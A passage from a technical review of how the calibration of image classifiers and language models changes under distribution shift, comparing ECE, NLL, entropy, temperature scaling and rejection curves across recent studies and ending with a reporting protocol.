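Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* compared three older networks with three newer ones. The older ones were ResNet-50, a ViT and Swin, a transformer that works on small windows of an image. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses design ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The test sets were ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 ImageNet-C sets, which cover 19 corruption types (the standard 15 and the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply) at five severities each.

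On clean images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT. ConvNeXt was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 77%.

As the corruptions became stronger, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the older networks became far worse calibrated, while the ECE of the newer ones changed little.

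Much of this apparently large improvement arose because the shift offset the newer networks' initial underconfidence. If each network's calibration errors all go in one direction, confidence on ImageNet-V2 rose relative to accuracy by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer networks and by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. These ranges overlap, so ECE changed in opposite directions mostly because the networks' initial calibration differed.

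The comparison is fairer if calibration error on clean images is removed first. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's clean ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. This benefit shrank quickly as corruption increased, as expected if underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of the shift. But the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, even after temperature scaling. Underconfidence therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, which agrees with the slower rise in ECE that Minderer and colleagues found for ViT and MLP-Mixer after temperature scaling.

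The causes of the initial underconfidence and the remaining improvement are unclear. All three newer networks were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, while ResNet-50 and Swin were trained only on the 1,000-class version. The networks also differ in architecture and in the techniques used to discourage overconfidence during training. With only one network per design, the comparison cannot separate these possible causes.

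### Medical and satellite images

The fall in ECE did not occur on medical images. The same study fine-tuned two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT and BEiT, on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. When the researchers corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, ECE rose as accuracy fell for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the pattern on ImageNet comes from training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than the architecture. The ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, so small differences in ECE on it are unreliable.

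*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE was 0.055 for a pretrained ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and 0.235 for a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the shift is a change of hospital, both networks were pretrained, and the ViT had a higher ECE (0.163) than the DenseNet (0.122).

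Lehmann and colleagues tested whether pretraining on satellite and aerial images helps with such images. They left the networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on each network's output. The eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had higher average ECE than the seven general-purpose ones at every severity of cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. At the highest severity, the averages were 0.56 and 0.39 for cloud and 0.33 and 0.19 for blur, and almost all of the error was overconfidence.

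They suggest that the satellite networks' internal representations change too little when an image is corrupted. Similarity between the representations of clean and corrupted images averaged 0.82 for the satellite networks and 0.61 for the others, where 1 means that the arrangement of the images in the representation stays the same. If the representation hardly changes, the linear classifier's confidence will hardly drop.

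This evidence is only a correlation. Panopticon's representation changed little, yet this satellite network made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups also differ in architecture and size. General-purpose pretraining often includes blurred and recoloured images, so some of the general-purpose networks may have learned from distortions similar to those in the test.

### Calibration rankings under shift

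An engineer who chooses a model by its ECE on clean satellite images can easily choose the wrong one for cloudy images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 networks on clean images and again at the third of five cloud severities. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The τ was 0.39 for accuracy but 0.07 for ECE, which means that about 64 of the 120 pairs of networks kept their order by ECE and 56 reversed it.

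The best-calibrated network also depended on the corruption. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) but the lowest under cloud at the third severity level (0.09). Under motion blur at the same level, its ECE was also 0.09, but it ranked in the middle, and the best network had 0.04.

Some of this instability is probably noise in the clean ranking. All the clean ECEs lie between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, too few to measure differences of one or two percentage points reliably. The differences under cloud are much larger, so the rankings are more stable, with a τ for ECE of 0.72 between the third and fifth severities.

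Minderer and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that if no other network beat a given network on both accuracy and ECE on ImageNet, the same was true on shifted test sets. They compared networks of widely varying quality and considered accuracy and calibration together. Testing on clean data can therefore help rule out a poor family of networks, but it is a weak guide for choosing among networks that all have low ECE.

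### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to a clear photograph and a foggy one. If a network is overconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature is above 1, which also reduces overconfidence under shift, though often not by enough. If the network is underconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature is below 1, which also raises confidence on shifted images, where confidence may already be too high.

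The hypothetical ten-class model from the discussion of ECE illustrates the second case. On clean data, its accuracy is 86% and its confidence is 77%, so the best temperature is about 0.85. The table shows the results of applying that temperature at each step of the distortion.

| Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 77% | 86% | 0.09 | 0 |
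| 70% | 68% | 78% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 54% | 59% | 69% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 38% | 50% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling removes the calibration error on clean images but increases it at every level of distortion. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports this effect for EVA, whose ECE after temperature scaling was 0.018 higher at severity 4 and 0.034 higher at severity 5. Three corrections that are more flexible than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at those severities. They too adjust only the network's output and are fitted on clean images.

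The next table shows how temperature scaling changed ECE in three studies from 2026.

| Study | Network and shifted test set | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues | Satellite networks, third severity of cloud | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | General-purpose networks, third severity of cloud | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| Dong and colleagues | LeNet, shift to MNIST digits | 0.273 | 0.277 |
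| Dong and colleagues | LeNet, shift to SVHN house numbers | 0.619 | 0.613 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DenseNet, CIFAR-100-C | 0.412 | 0.133 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DenseNet, corrupted Tiny-ImageNet | 0.258 | 0.362 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DenseNet, FMoW satellite images | 0.419 | 0.057 |

The large improvement on CIFAR-100-C shows that temperature scaling can help considerably even under shift. A network that is very overconfident on clean images gets a high temperature, which also removes much of its overconfidence on corrupted ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the fitted temperature was probably below 1, which raises confidence. This would also explain why temperature scaling increased ECE even more, from 0.154 to 0.476 on the corrupted images, for a network trained with focal loss. Focal loss lowers confidence by giving less weight to examples that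 the network already classifies confidently.

The FMoW result is weaker evidence. Its test images differ from the training images in date and region, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the validation images they used to fit the temperature came from the training dates and regions. If the validation images came from other dates or regions, the temperature was already partly adapted to the shift.

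Although the averages under cloud were nearly unchanged, temperature scaling increased ECE for ten of the 16 networks and reduced it for six. The largest increase was for Swin-Tiny, from 0.09 to about 0.16, which removed most of its advantage under cloud. The largest decrease was for Prithvi, from 0.59 to about 0.52, which still left it badly overconfident.

Prithvi's NLL improved much more, falling by 3.28. As with its ensemble, the likely reason is that the probability of the correct class rose from almost zero to slightly more on many images. This reduces NLL a great deal but makes little difference to a user who relies on the model's confidence.

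Temperature scaling can also worsen NLL. On the corrupted Criteo advertisements in the 2019 benchmark, it raised the plain network's median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829. A temperature below 1 is a likely explanation here too, since a temperature above 1 would normally reduce an overconfident network's NLL.

A temperature fitted on clean data often still helps under mild shift. It improved the calibration of the newer networks at ImageNet-C severities 1 and 2, and it greatly reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-A, however, it made ConvNeXt's calibration worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* recommends ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use, which is reasonable if the expected shift is mild.

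Even a temperature suited to the shift would help little if confidence no longer separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Lehmann and colleagues measured this separation by rejecting the least confident predictions first and comparing the remaining error with that under an ideal rejection order. Averaged over all rejection rates, the excess error was 0.038 on clean images and 0.187 at the third severity of cloud. Changing the temperature largely preserves the order of predictions by confidence, so it can do little to reduce this excess error.

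### Corrections that go beyond one temperature

Unlabelled images from the new setting can substitute for the missing labels. Dong and colleagues trained networks on two of three collections of digit images and tested them on the third. Their method builds on their theorem about when a shift leaves calibration unchanged. An additional classifier estimates the true class probabilities. Training then penalises differences between the average estimates for labelled and unlabelled images that have similar predictions.

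For the shift to MNIST, the new method reduced LeNet's ECE from 0.273 to 0.085. An earlier method, which creates artificial calibration data by blending unlabelled images, reduced it to 0.091. For the much larger shift to SVHN house numbers, the new method reduced ECE from 0.619 to 0.215, and the earlier one only to 0.524. Calibration with correct SVHN labels reduced it to 0.010. The new method's remaining error is unsurprising, because the additional classifier also learned from the original labelled digits and can misjudge house numbers too.

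Zhang and colleagues change the training instead and use no images from the new setting. Their method filters fine detail out of some training images, because networks often rely on fine patterns that a shift alters. It also adjusts any training step that would worsen calibration on the unaltered images. This reduced DenseNet's ECE from 0.235 to 0.090 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.122 to 0.024 on Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 result is stronger evidence because the filter works much like JPEG compression, one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so training with it partly prepares the network for that test.

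The benefit was less clear for a pretrained ViT on Camelyon17. ECE on the shifted images fell from 0.163 to 0.101, but accuracy fell too, from 82% to 76%.

Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible classifiers and so can be less certain about some inputs than others. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Some of the improvement under cloud may therefore come from lower confidence on all images, as it probably did for variational inference on rotated digits.

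### Multiple-choice questions

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can divide the probability of each answer letter by the total for all the answer letters. If the model gives 30% to A, 5% to B, 3% to C, 2% to D and 60% to other tokens, the rescaled probabilities of the four answers are 75%, 12.5%, 7.5% and 5%. This makes the model a four-class classifier, so all three measures apply as they do to images. However, the rescaling hides the 60% that the model gave to other tokens.

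Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned the open language model Llama3-8B on the school science questions of ARC-Easy. They tested it on three other question sets: SciQ (also science), ARC-Challenge (harder than ARC-Easy) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The last column of the table shows the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average confidence if all the calibration error is overconfidence.

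| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 0.065 | 99.4% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 99.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 98.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | 97.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points from ARC-Easy to CommonsenseQA, while implied confidence fell by only about two points. The model assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer it chose, so its ECE was close to its error rate.

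At least for ARC-Challenge and SciQ, most of the difference in ECE comes from how difficult the questions are, which hardly affected the model's confidence, and not from the change of question set between training and testing. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE there was still 0.172, and when they fine-tuned it on SciQ, its ECE there was 0.064. Training on ARC-Easy instead raised ECE on each set by about 0.01 or less.

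Xie and colleagues also found that models were best calibrated early in fine-tuning, and that further training raised confidence a lot but accuracy only a little. Their method keeps a copy of the early model and penalises the final model for departing from its predictions. It also uses the early model's internal representations to estimate how typical each example is of each class. ECE fell to 0.093 on ARC-Challenge, 0.025 on SciQ and 0.125 on CommonsenseQA. By the same calculation as in the table, average confidence was about 94% on ARC-Easy and 86% on CommonsenseQA, so the model's confidence now dropped more on hard questions. However, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.8% to 77.6%.

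Label smoothing, which trains a model to assign slightly less than 100% probability to the correct answer, gave no such improvement on ARC-Challenge, where ECE was 0.187. All of these results come from fine-tuned models that are small by 2026 standards, so they are weak evidence about the calibration of leading models.

### Free-text answers

Free text has no fixed list of classes. A model divides its probability among many texts with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it also falls with length. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 90% has a probability of only 12%, even if the model gives no probability to any answer with a different meaning.

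NLL computed against one reference answer penalises a model for wording the answer differently. Entropy over possible texts measures variety of wording as well as doubt about the answer, and it cannot be compared with a maximum of $\ln K$ because there is no fixed number of classes. ECE needs one confidence per answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct, and both can be unclear when an answer has several parts.

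Researchers can approximate classes by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If seven of ten answers name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%, and researchers can calculate ECE over many such questions. NLL is still a problem because a correct answer missing from the samples would have an estimated probability of zero. The confidence also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperatures close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the measured confidence approaches 100% whether or not the answer is right.

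## Reading the three measures together

Testing a model on labelled images at a range of shift severities gives one curve each for negative log-likelihood (NLL), expected calibration error (ECE) and mean predictive entropy. These curves often seem to conflict, and a relation between NLL and entropy explains many of these cases.

### Why NLL equals entropy for a calibrated model

As in the decomposition of NLL, let $\pi_k$ be the share of inputs with predictive distribution $q$ whose correct class is $k$. If the whole predictive distribution is calibrated, $\pi_k = q_k$ for every class, so the average NLL of these inputs is

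$$-\sum_k \pi_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k = H(q)$$

The same holds for every other predictive distribution the model gives, so mean NLL over all inputs equals mean entropy. On a finite test set the two differ slightly by chance.

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) describes the general principle that every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching measure of uncertainty, which is the score a forecaster would expect if the stated probabilities $q_k$ were true. For NLL this measure is entropy, and for the Brier score it is $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. Model B's confidence always equals its accuracy, and at 50% accuracy the Brier measure is 0.722, the same as the model's Brier score.

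The proof requires the whole distribution to be calibrated, not just the confidence. Suppose a model always assigns probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% to three classes. It is right half the time, but whenever it is wrong, the correct class is the one with 5%. Its ECE is zero, but its NLL is 1.844 and its entropy is only 0.856.

For a ten-class model with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$ that spreads the remaining probability evenly, the difference is

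$$\text{NLL} - H = (c - a)\,\ln\frac{9c}{1-c}$$

The logarithm is positive whenever $c$ is above 10%, so the difference is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. It can be computed without bins, but its size differs from the calibration term of the NLL. For model A, whose confidence stays at 95%, the difference at 50% accuracy is 2.31, while the calibration term is 0.83.

A model can have equal mean NLL and mean entropy without being calibrated, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model of this kind has 95% confidence on half of the images and is right on 85% of them. On the other half, it has 50% confidence and is right on 73.4%. Mean NLL and mean entropy are both 1.05, but the ECE is 0.167. Ten points of overconfidence at 95% cancel 23 points of underconfidence at 50% because the logarithm is larger at higher confidence. So a difference of zero between NLL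 and entropy is weak evidence of calibration, although a large difference is evidence of miscalibration.

Researchers also use this comparison for generated text, where ECE is hard to define. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a language model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its NLL on human text. They tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found that entropy per token was above NLL and rose as the text got longer.

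In a classifier, entropy higher than the NLL would indicate underconfidence, but this language model's entropy is higher for another reason. It is measured on the model's own text, in which early mistakes make later words harder to predict, while the NLL is measured on human text. This problem does not arise in a severity sweep, because a classifier's NLL and entropy are computed on the same images.

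### Three models under the same shift

The table compares models A and B, which are both 50% accurate, with a model that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | NLL | Mean entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 2.62 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities | 10% | 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

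ECE separates model A from B and the equal-probability model, which both have a perfect score. Accuracy separates the equal-probability model from A and B, which are equally accurate. Entropy differs for all three models but can't be used to rank them, because the right amount of entropy on labelled images depends on how well the model can predict the label.

NLL also differs across the three models. It is best for B, followed by the equal-probability model and then A. Ranking A last makes sense for someone who bets at the stated odds, but not for someone who only needs the most correct answers, since A is right five times as often as the equal-probability model.

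NLL alone also does not show what is wrong with a model. Model A is 56% accurate, but its NLL of 2.31 is almost the same as the equal-probability model's 2.30. Its entropy of 0.31 and ECE of 0.39 show that it is overconfident.

The difference between NLL and entropy also indicates miscalibration in real networks. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the difference calculated from Zamyatin and colleagues' figures is 2.22 for the single network, 1.96 for BatchEnsemble, 1.61 for dropout and 1.09 for the deep ensemble. ECE ranks the four methods in the same order. All four differences are well above zero, so even the ensemble was far from calibrated.

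### Common patterns in a sweep

| NLL | ECE | Mean entropy | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays near zero | Rises | The shift removes information, and confidence falls with accuracy |
| Rises | Rises | Stays flat | Accuracy falls, but confidence does not |
| Rises | Falls at first | Rises slowly | The model was underconfident on clean data |
| Rises | Depends on the cause | High from the start | Confidence is low on every input, or the clean data are ambiguous |

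In the first pattern, which model B follows, NLL and entropy should rise by the same amount. If NLL rises much more than entropy while ECE stays near zero, the model may be assigning the wrong probabilities to the classes it did not predict, or overconfidence and underconfidence may be cancelling within the bins.

Model A follows the second pattern, with an ECE that rises from 0 to 0.45 as its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

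The third pattern is easy to mistake for an improvement. It appears in the model that starts at 86% accuracy and 77% confidence, whose ECE falls before it rises. This model's NLL minus entropy rises steadily from the clean images to the strongest distortion, with values of −0.31, −0.06, 0.13 and 0.26. Like the signed calibration gap, it crosses zero where the model changes from underconfident to overconfident.

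High entropy on clean data can come from ambiguous images or from an underconfident model, and comparing it with NLL helps distinguish the two. NLL is as high as entropy if the images are ambiguous and the model is calibrated, but lower than entropy if the model is underconfident. For example, a model that always has 60% confidence has an entropy of 1.55 on clean images, but at 98% accuracy its NLL is 0.56.

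That model goes from severe underconfidence at 98% accuracy to severe overconfidence at 20% accuracy, and its ECE is zero when accuracy passes 60%. Its ECE is 0.38 at the first severity and 0.40 at the last, so someone comparing only those two values would conclude that its calibration had hardly changed.

### Two disagreements in the 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues' tables contain two cases where ECE and NLL lead to different conclusions. The figures are medians over the corrupted versions of each test set.

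| Dataset | Method | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Plain network | 2.912 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | 3.046 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Criteo | Plain network | 0.788 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
| Criteo | Deep ensemble | 0.552 | 0.366 | 0.100 |

These Brier scores are evidently sums over the classes. The paper's formula also divides by the number of classes, but with 1,000 classes that would make the highest possible score 0.002.

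On ImageNet, dropout's confidence was closer to its accuracy than the plain network's was, but dropout's probabilities were worse overall. The same is true at the lower and upper quartiles. A few extreme probabilities probably don't fully explain dropout's higher NLL, because its Brier score was also higher and they have little effect on that score. Most likely, dropout's predictions contained less information about the correct class.

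The tables do not show how that information was lost. Dropout may have been less accurate, or it may have divided its probability badly among the other 999 classes, which ECE does not measure. The tables omit both entropy and accuracy, though the paper shows accuracy in box plots. Ovadia and colleagues also computed the quartiles separately for each measure, so the corrupted set with the median NLL may not be the one with the median ECE.

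On ImageNet, temperature scaling had a lower NLL and Brier score than dropout at all three quartiles. The paper's summary of its image results describes dropout as consistently better than temperature scaling, but the ImageNet tables support this only for ECE.

On the Criteo advertisements, the plain network and the ensemble had almost the same ECE but very different NLLs. A constant forecast of 25% has an NLL of 0.562 and a Brier score of about 0.375. The plain network has a similar Brier score to this baseline but a much worse NLL. This suggests that it gave some correct answers a probability close to zero, which adds a lot to the NLL but only a limited amount to the Brier score.

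*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) has a small example of this effect. An event has a true probability of 10% for half of the inputs and 90% for the rest, and a model predicts a probability close to 0 for the first half and close to 1 for the rest. With predictions of 1% and 99%, the ECE is 0.09 and the NLL is 0.47. With predictions of 0.0001% and 99.9999%, the ECE is 0.10 and the NLL is 1.38. More extreme predictions increase the NLL without limit, but the ECE never exceeds 0.10.

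The equal ECEs on Criteo therefore do not mean that the two methods were equally well calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its components, and on the calibration component the ensemble did better than the other methods over most of the range of corruption. One possible reason is that this component squares the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency, while ECE averages their absolute size. If every prediction is off by 0.1, the average gap is 0.1 and the average squared gap is 0.01. If a fifth of the predictions are off by 0.5 and the rest are exact, the average gap is still 0.1, but the average squared gap is 0.05.

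Another possible reason is that ECE groups predictions by confidence, so it puts a 70% prediction of a click in the same bin as a 70% prediction of no click. If the model predicts too many clicks, the errors in the two kinds of prediction can cancel. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

They also do not support a simple ranking on this task. The ensemble's resolution fell faster than any other method's, and dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the tokens were random.

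### Accuracy above a confidence threshold

None of the three measures directly shows how many predictions will be right if a system accepts only those above a certain confidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the predictions above each threshold, so a user who needs 95% accuracy can read off the lowest threshold that achieves it. On a mixture of digits and letters, accuracy stayed low for dropout even at high thresholds, while deep ensembles did much better.

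The plot needs a second curve showing the number of predictions above each threshold, because 99% accuracy is of little use if only a handful of predictions exceed the threshold.

Ovadia and colleagues plotted both curves for digits rotated by 60 degrees. Variational inference had the lowest confidence overall and the highest accuracy among confident predictions. It therefore made fewer confident mistakes, which matters for a postal machine with a fixed confidence threshold.

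This does not show that variational inference's confidence better separated the digits it classified correctly from those it misclassified. A general drop in confidence could also produce this result, because it leaves fewer predictions above the threshold, and those that remain tend to be the easiest. Comparing the methods at the same number of accepted predictions would distinguish the two explanations.

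In the benchmark's DNA test, even the best method was wrong on more than 35% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 10% of such predictions. Accuracy on the trained classes alone was about 80% across all confidence levels.

The DNA result also depends on how many sequences came from unseen bacteria. Suppose a classifier is at least 90% confident on 60% of the known sequences and 30% of the unseen ones, and is right on 95% of the known sequences it is confident about. Then 63% of its confident predictions are correct if there are equal numbers of known and unseen sequences, and 90% are correct if there are nine known sequences for each unseen one.

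A confidence threshold can also fail when every class appeared in the training data. Lehmann and colleagues found that at the highest severity of simulated cloud, thresholding rejected almost no predictions, although average accuracy had fallen to 15%. Plotting the number of accepted predictions against the threshold would reveal this failure, and a developer could do so without labels.

### Accuracy against the share rejected

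Ashukha and colleagues object that a fixed threshold treats models with different temperatures unequally. Suppose a ten-class model has 95% confidence on half of the images and is right on 98% of them, and has 80% confidence on the rest and is right on 70% of those. A temperature of 2 lowers the two confidences to 59% and 40% but leaves every predicted class unchanged.

| Threshold | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy at temperature 2 |
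|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84%, all images accepted | 98%, half accepted |
| 90% | 98%, half accepted | none accepted |

At the 50% threshold, the second version looks much more accurate, although it has learned nothing new. Ashukha and colleagues therefore prefer to plot accuracy against the share of predictions rejected, with the least confident rejected first. On this plot, both versions have an accuracy of 84% with no rejections and 98% with half rejected.

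This curve is less sensitive to temperature but still depends on it, because with more than two classes, changing the temperature can reorder the predictions by confidence. The effect can be large. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved how well confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

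They also give an example in which the less useful model has the better NLL, Brier score and ECE. Two models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always has 95% confidence. The second is right 40% of the time, with 60% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on the second model's 60% predictions never makes a mistake. With the first model, 5% of the investments fail, and the investor can't tell from the confidence which ones will.

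The ECE is zero for the first model and 0.4 for the second. On the rejection curve, the second model's accuracy rises from 40% to 100% once the investor rejects 60% of its predictions, while the first model's stays at 95%. The first model is still better for someone who has to act on every prediction.

A similar reversal occurs with real networks. Galil and colleagues compared an EfficientNet-V2-XL with a small vision transformer on ImageNet. The EfficientNet was more accurate overall, but its accuracy never exceeded 95%, however many predictions they rejected. The transformer's accuracy was above 95% whenever they kept fewer than half of its predictions.

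The two groups disagree about summarising this ability with AUROC, here the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Ashukha and colleagues consider it invalid for comparing models, because each model has a different set of errors to detect. Galil and colleagues use it to compare models because it depends less on accuracy than other summaries do. The stock example supports some caution, since the model with 40% accuracy has a perfect AUROC of 1. A rejection curve avoids this problem because it starts at the model's accuracy before any predictions are rejected.

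### Which measure to report first

Several works from 2026 recommend proper scoring rules as the main measure and calibration error as a supplement. Valdenegro-Toro prefers proper scoring rules for evaluating uncertainty and uses calibration plots and errors alongside them. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly separates proper scores, which evaluate the whole predictive distribution, from narrower tests, which diagnose particular faults. Lehmann and colleagues add that NLL and the Brier score depend on the probability given to each label, while ECE depends only on averages within bins.

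Small test sets are another reason to put ECE second. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* evaluates language models that judge other models' answers, with only 24 test items in each comparison. Even with four bins, each bin holds only six items, so the paper interprets calibration error only in aggregate across many comparisons.

The argument for proper scores has a limit because NLL improves when predictions become more accurate, even if the uncertainty estimates do not. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) make this point in *UfM* about networks that estimate distance from camera images, and therefore consider NLL most informative for comparing methods with similar predictions.

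Sudhakar and colleagues also consider calibration measures uninformative when accuracy is poor everywhere, as it can be after a very large shift, and suggest histograms of predictive entropy instead. This is reasonable for classifiers too, because when almost every prediction is wrong, ECE is close to the average confidence, as it is for unseen classes. A histogram is more informative because it shows whether all predictions are moderately uncertain or a minority are still very confident. It still needs to be shown beside the histogram for clean data.

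### A reporting protocol

Reporting practice varies widely between fields. Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers on models pretrained for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported ECE, a reliability diagram or the Brier score. For a study of uncertainty under shift, a reader needs the following to interpret the curves:

1. Plot accuracy beside every curve of NLL, ECE or entropy, starting at severity zero. State which data set the temperature and all other settings.
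2. Give the signed calibration gap with the ECE, and the mean entropy with the NLL, so that readers can tell overconfidence from underconfidence.
3. Publish the values for each corruption type and severity as well as the averages. Take accuracy, NLL and ECE from the same test set when explaining a disagreement between them.
4. Train each model several times and show the spread between runs.
5. State the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, and the number of test images. Include the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have with the same bins and images.
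6. Draw the entropy CDFs for familiar and unfamiliar inputs on the same axes.
7. If users can reject predictions, plot accuracy against the share rejected. For a fixed threshold, also give the number of predictions accepted and the proportion of unseen-class inputs in the test.
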